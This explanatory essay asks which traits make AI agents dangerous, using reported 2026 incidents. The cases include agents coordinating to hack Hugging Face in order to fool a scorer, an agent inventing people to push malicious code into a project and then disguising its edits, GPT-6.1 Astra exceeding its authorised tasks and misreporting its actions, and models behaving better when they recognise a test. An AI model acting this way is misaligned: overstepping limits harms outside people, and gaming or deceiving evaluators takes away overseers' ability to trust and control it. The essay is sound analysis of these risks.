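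When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, such as exploiting a bug in the test or looking for the hidden answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. An agent that looks hard for a way to succeed may find one that its developers didn't want, so a high score on long tasks can partly reflect a readiness to break rules.

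### Lasting memory and continual learning

Herd now considers continual learning an important step towards dangerous AI, and Sekatskaya thinks that genuine agency requires continuity over time. Van Duijn and colleagues list three ways to give an agent memory: training it further, lengthening its input while compressing older material, and keeping notes in a separate store. Only further training changes the network's weights.

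An agent that made a mistake with a bus timetable can write "check Sunday services separately" in a file and read the note before its next job. Notes work less well for skills that nobody can put into words. A beginner can't learn to ride a bicycle from a description of balance, however accurate. A system whose weights changed with practice might learn such skills.

Continual learning in this stronger sense would be a new component. Developers still generally keep a model's weights fixed between releases, partly because training a network on new material can overwrite what it learned earlier, and presumably also because a model that changed every day would need new safety tests every day. Products instead combine a fixed model with notes and long inputs. These change the model's circumstances, but they are components of the larger system. The systems of 2026 therefore have lasting memory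 but little continual learning.

### Situational awareness

Situational awareness is a system's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, including whether it is being tested. Herd included it in what he meant by "sapient AI" in 2023. It doesn't require a new component, because it is the understanding of one subject, which a model can learn a lot about from text about AI. Recognising a test also doesn't require the kind of introspection that Lindsey investigated, since the wording of the task often contains clues.

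A model's ability to recognise tests could have a threshold effect on safety testing, however. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 20% of the tasks it thinks are real but never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises three out of four tests, testers will see it break its instructions in only 5% of tests. If it recognises every test, they will never see it break its instructions.

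Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, because an attack on an imaginary company hurts nobody. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested it in simulations with OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned software supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set. In some tests, Astra attacked even though its instructions allowed only targets on a list.

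AISI acknowledged that awareness of the simulation might have influenced these results. Astra's reasoning sometimes identified an action as out of bounds and then justified it as harmless, which it would be in a simulation. The rate in real use could therefore be lower than 29.2%, or higher if Astra sometimes held back because it recognised a test. Astra still did what its instructions prohibited, and developers need a model to follow instructions whether or not it takes a situation to be real.

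### The ability to improve AI systems

Toner's examples of milestones include AI that does all AI research, which is the clearest threshold effect among the five candidates. OpenAI has proposed that laboratories track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors.

METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to the use of AI, though it considered that share very uncertain. Anthropic's estimate, published in the documentation for its model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times. METR's was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't yet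 released.

Anthropic's employees gave much larger numbers. In informal votes, they estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these votes as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. A simple formula shows how far apart the two can be. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor of *s* and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

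1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*).

With *s* = 12 and *f* = 0.55, the speed-up is about 2. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the speed-up would be only 2.2. If it did 90% instantly, the remaining 10% would limit the speed-up to 10. Toner's milestone would remove that limit, although experiments would still take time and chips.

The systems of late 2026 are still well short of that. METR learned that AI contributes to Anthropic's research mainly by assisting, rather than by working fully autonomously. iXBT reported that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 29% of those that involved building environments to train and test models. OpenAI researchers said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came mostly from people. One of them thought he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure that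 this would last.

Zvi Mowshowitz takes a more alarming view in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He adds that someone looking only at public models can still argue that progress has been steady apart from one step up, but that the unreleased models rule this out. The steady rise of the Epoch index may therefore be falsely reassuring.

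His extrapolation relies on an estimate that outsiders can't check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident in this conclusion. Its measure also covers tasks that are easy to verify, where AI does best. There is fairly good evidence for a substantial acceleration, but much weaker evidence that AI is about to take over the rest of the work.

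### Goals that outlast the task

Many people think the real difference between a tool and a dangerous AI is whether its goal ever ends. Bostrom's paperclip machine has a goal that never ends, unlike a bus planner's assistant that stops when the timetable is finished. Herd's comments in 2023 suggest a similar view.

Such a goal would be a new component if training had built it into the network. But a file of standing instructions could have much the same effect, and so could a person who set a task with no natural end. The block-tower tests covered only assigned goals. The incidents of 2026 are more informative because investigators could read what the agents wrote while breaking the rules.

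### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity problems called ExploitGym. Each agent had to obtain a hidden string of text from a program by using one particular flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken that way, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI meant to isolate all the agents from one another.

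*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at the non-profit METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another non-profit. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through shared software and turned it into a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined an attack that gave them access to private data at Hugging Face.

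The agents had quickly found a shortcut to the hidden strings. But from a paper about ExploitGym, they had come to believe that an automatic scorer would read the record of their actions and fail anyone who had used a shortcut. ("Believe" here means that their behaviour and written reasoning fit this belief, in the sense of Dennett's intentional stance.) So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues concluded that this was the main motive for the attack, ahead of stealing answers. Roughly 30% of the agents whose reasons they classified were chiefly looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts.

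The belief was false. OpenAI's scorer didn't read the records, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the strings they already had. Their situational awareness was partly accurate, since they knew they were in an evaluation and that Hugging Face was outside its limits. But they were badly wrong about how they would be scored, and that mistake drove the attack. An AI system evidently doesn't need an accurate picture of its situation to do damage. A more accurate picture might even have prevented this attack, though it would have let the agents cheat more easily.

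The agents built on earlier work even though their weights were fixed. One agent whose budget was running out passed a file of findings to a newcomer with the same task and far more time, and the newcomer later directed much of the project. Others invented mailboxes and a way of signing messages, which later agents copied. The board gave the group a lasting memory that individual agents lacked. OpenAI had erased an earlier board only days before, and the agents made another.

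Agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But another agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher under a pretext. The investigators' search found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none did so.

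These findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from their report. The roughly 1,300 records they examined were too long to read in full, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and warn that its summaries may be too charitable.

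### The tests at the AI Security Institute

Later in July, AISI had an incident of its own. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents built on seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of the runs, the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

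In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a real volunteer to accept the code. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier contributions to make them look harmless. The volunteer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said the margin between success and failure was narrow in several cases.

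The figures imply that unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about 21%, and in 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 3%. These percentages are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and reused, and most of the actions were part of one sustained effort. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters and given the agents internet access.

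According to AISI, the agents did all this to complete the challenge. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge look unsolvable within the rules. But agents also overstepped in runs where their instructions were sufficient to solve it as intended. AISI couldn't establish when, if ever, the agents recognised that they were dealing with real people. An agent that mistakes real people for part of a game could be as harmful as one that knows they are real, but the first needs better situational awareness and the second needs different priorities.

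### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Both incidents happened in hacking tests with some of the safeguards off. GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, is a model for general use, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026 but then decided not to. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. It also gave inaccurate accounts of its actions more often than its predecessor did.

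At the same time, the model was better at finishing difficult tasks without giving up. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes how hard it is to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its limits. An expired password and a missing permission can look alike to an agent because both block the job. A person usually knows that the expired password is a nuisance and the missing permission is someone's decision. Training that rewards only finished jobs gives a model little reason to treat them differently.

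This makes GPT-6.1 Astra the best evidence that ability at long tasks can bring problems. The model that did most of the work in the Hugging Face attack also fits the pattern, since the investigators call it a "highly persistent" internal model. But the evidence is thin, because OpenAI hasn't established what caused the problem and a single regression could have another cause.

A system can make a false report without intending to deceive. Shkolnikov imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it will make the trade and deny it, which looks like a cover-up even though the two decisions are independent. To show deceit, researchers would have to find that false reports become more common when they bring an advantage. If GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its work just as often when nothing was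 at stake, that would point to carelessness. The agent in AISI's test looks more deceptive by this standard, because it changed its story after someone challenged it.

### Did the agents need goals of their own?

Kenton and colleagues' method for telling a goal from a means also applies to the attack on Hugging Face. If access to the company's systems had been the agents' goal, they should have kept trying to get it whether or not it helped with the test. But the agent that had directed much of the cheating apparently stopped pursuing access once the search turned up no link to its target, and activity fell sharply on 12 July. This evidence is imperfect because a large group of agents stopped running at about the same time, probably shut down by something external. Still, it fits the investigators' view that the attack was a means to a better score.

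The agents' treatment of one another is harder to explain. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the other agents. A few arranged for information to reach the board after their runs had ended. In one sense, these agents had goals that outlasted their tasks, since nobody had told them to help other agents and they could gain nothing from it.

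This falls well short of an agenda like the paperclip machine's. The agents gave up their chances for something that was still a way to pass the test. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained them to collaborate with other agents in some situations, and they may have taken requests on the board as instructions. Many of those who volunteered also thought they had already spoiled their own chances. So they may have applied a trained habit where nobody wanted it, much as training on insecure code affected answers to unrelated questions in Betley and colleagues' work.

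In both cases, the agents only had to try hard to pass a test and give little weight to the limits on how they did it. As in the calculation about the off switch, giving the limits some weight wasn't always enough to stop them. Many of the Hugging Face agents wrote about the limits and went ahead anyway.

### Failures of containment, or dangerous agency?

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind these events. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American for *AI agents went rogue again*. Machine-learning systems have long found shortcuts that satisfy their goals only as literally stated. In these incidents, people built agents to find weaknesses and gave them flawed or permissive tests, and the agents did what they were asked to do. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National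 Cyber Security Centre, adds that the incidents had different causes, but in all of them nobody was monitoring the agents properly.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming in AI, draws a different lesson from the same events, in which agents from several developers kept choosing routes that nobody had authorised. He argues that the developers still can't prevent this, even with billions of dollars at stake. He doesn't claim that the behaviour is inevitable, and considers the science too immature to tell.

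Mitchell and Martin explain well how the agents came to reach real companies and people. Without internet access, AISI's agents couldn't have contacted anyone, and with solvable tasks, many of OpenAI's agents might never have looked for a way to cheat. But better instructions wouldn't have been enough. ExploitGym's instructions allowed agents to use only one flaw, AISI's agents overstepped even in some runs where the intended solution was available, and GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets that its instructions had excluded. Even when instructions don't mention outsiders, permission to attack a test target doesn't include permission to attack them.

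Monitoring has limits too. On 20 September, an agent in training at OpenAI bypassed the company's network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the training run. The agent did little in that time, but a more capable one might have done more.

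The word "agency" may make the disagreement between Mitchell and Hobbhahn look larger than it is. Mitchell is right that the incidents are not evidence of an AI with its own plans for the world, but Hobbhahn's worry doesn't require such an AI. A system that chooses harmful actions because it expects them to help with an assigned task is already an agent in the sense used here, and the fact that a person assigned the task doesn't reduce the harm. Containment failed because the agents were looking for gaps in it, which a chatbot in the strict sense can't do.

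### Is any of the five lines necessary or sufficient?

A feature isn't necessary for danger if an AI without it can cause harm, or at least act against its operators' wishes, and it isn't sufficient if a harmless system has it. Both kinds of case are easy to find or imagine for all five features.

| Proposed line | Harm without it | Harmless with it |
|---|---|---|
| Acting through tools over long tasks | A faulty warning system that launches missiles in one step | A coding agent that works for days on a sealed-off computer |
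| Lasting memory and continual learning | An agent that does its damage within a single run | An assistant that remembers a user's allergies |
| Situational awareness | The same faulty warning system | A chatbot that can tell when someone is testing it |
| Goals that outlast the task | The attack on Hugging Face | A program that always tries to keep a greenhouse warm |
| The ability to improve AI systems | The attempt to insert code during AISI's tests | A research assistant whose ideas people check before using them |

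One part of the first line, the ability to affect the world, is necessary by definition, because a system can't cause a catastrophe by its own actions unless it can act. Long tasks aren't essential, but they matter because most routes to catastrophe are long, and a system that has to get past many defences needs to keep going when something fails.

Memory, situational awareness and skill at AI research seem to make an already dangerous system worse rather than make a safe one dangerous. Memory lets agents build on each other's progress, as the message board did. Situational awareness could help a system hide bad behaviour from testers. AI that speeds up AI research leaves people less time to find and fix such problems, even if it is entirely obedient. A lasting goal would be more serious, because an agent with one wouldn't stop when its task ended. The events of 2026 provide little evidence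 that current systems have such goals.

A combination of traits comes closer to being sufficient. The agents that did harm could act on the outside world, were persistent and skilled enough to get past obstacles, and gave too little weight to the limits on their task. Only the last trait is missing from the list of five. It is perhaps the most important, because an equally skilled agent that reliably respected its limits would have reported that its task was impossible.

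None of this required a different kind of model from those used in chatbots. About 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with its filters against hacking switched off. The public can use the same model for ordinary requests, such as asking for a recipe.
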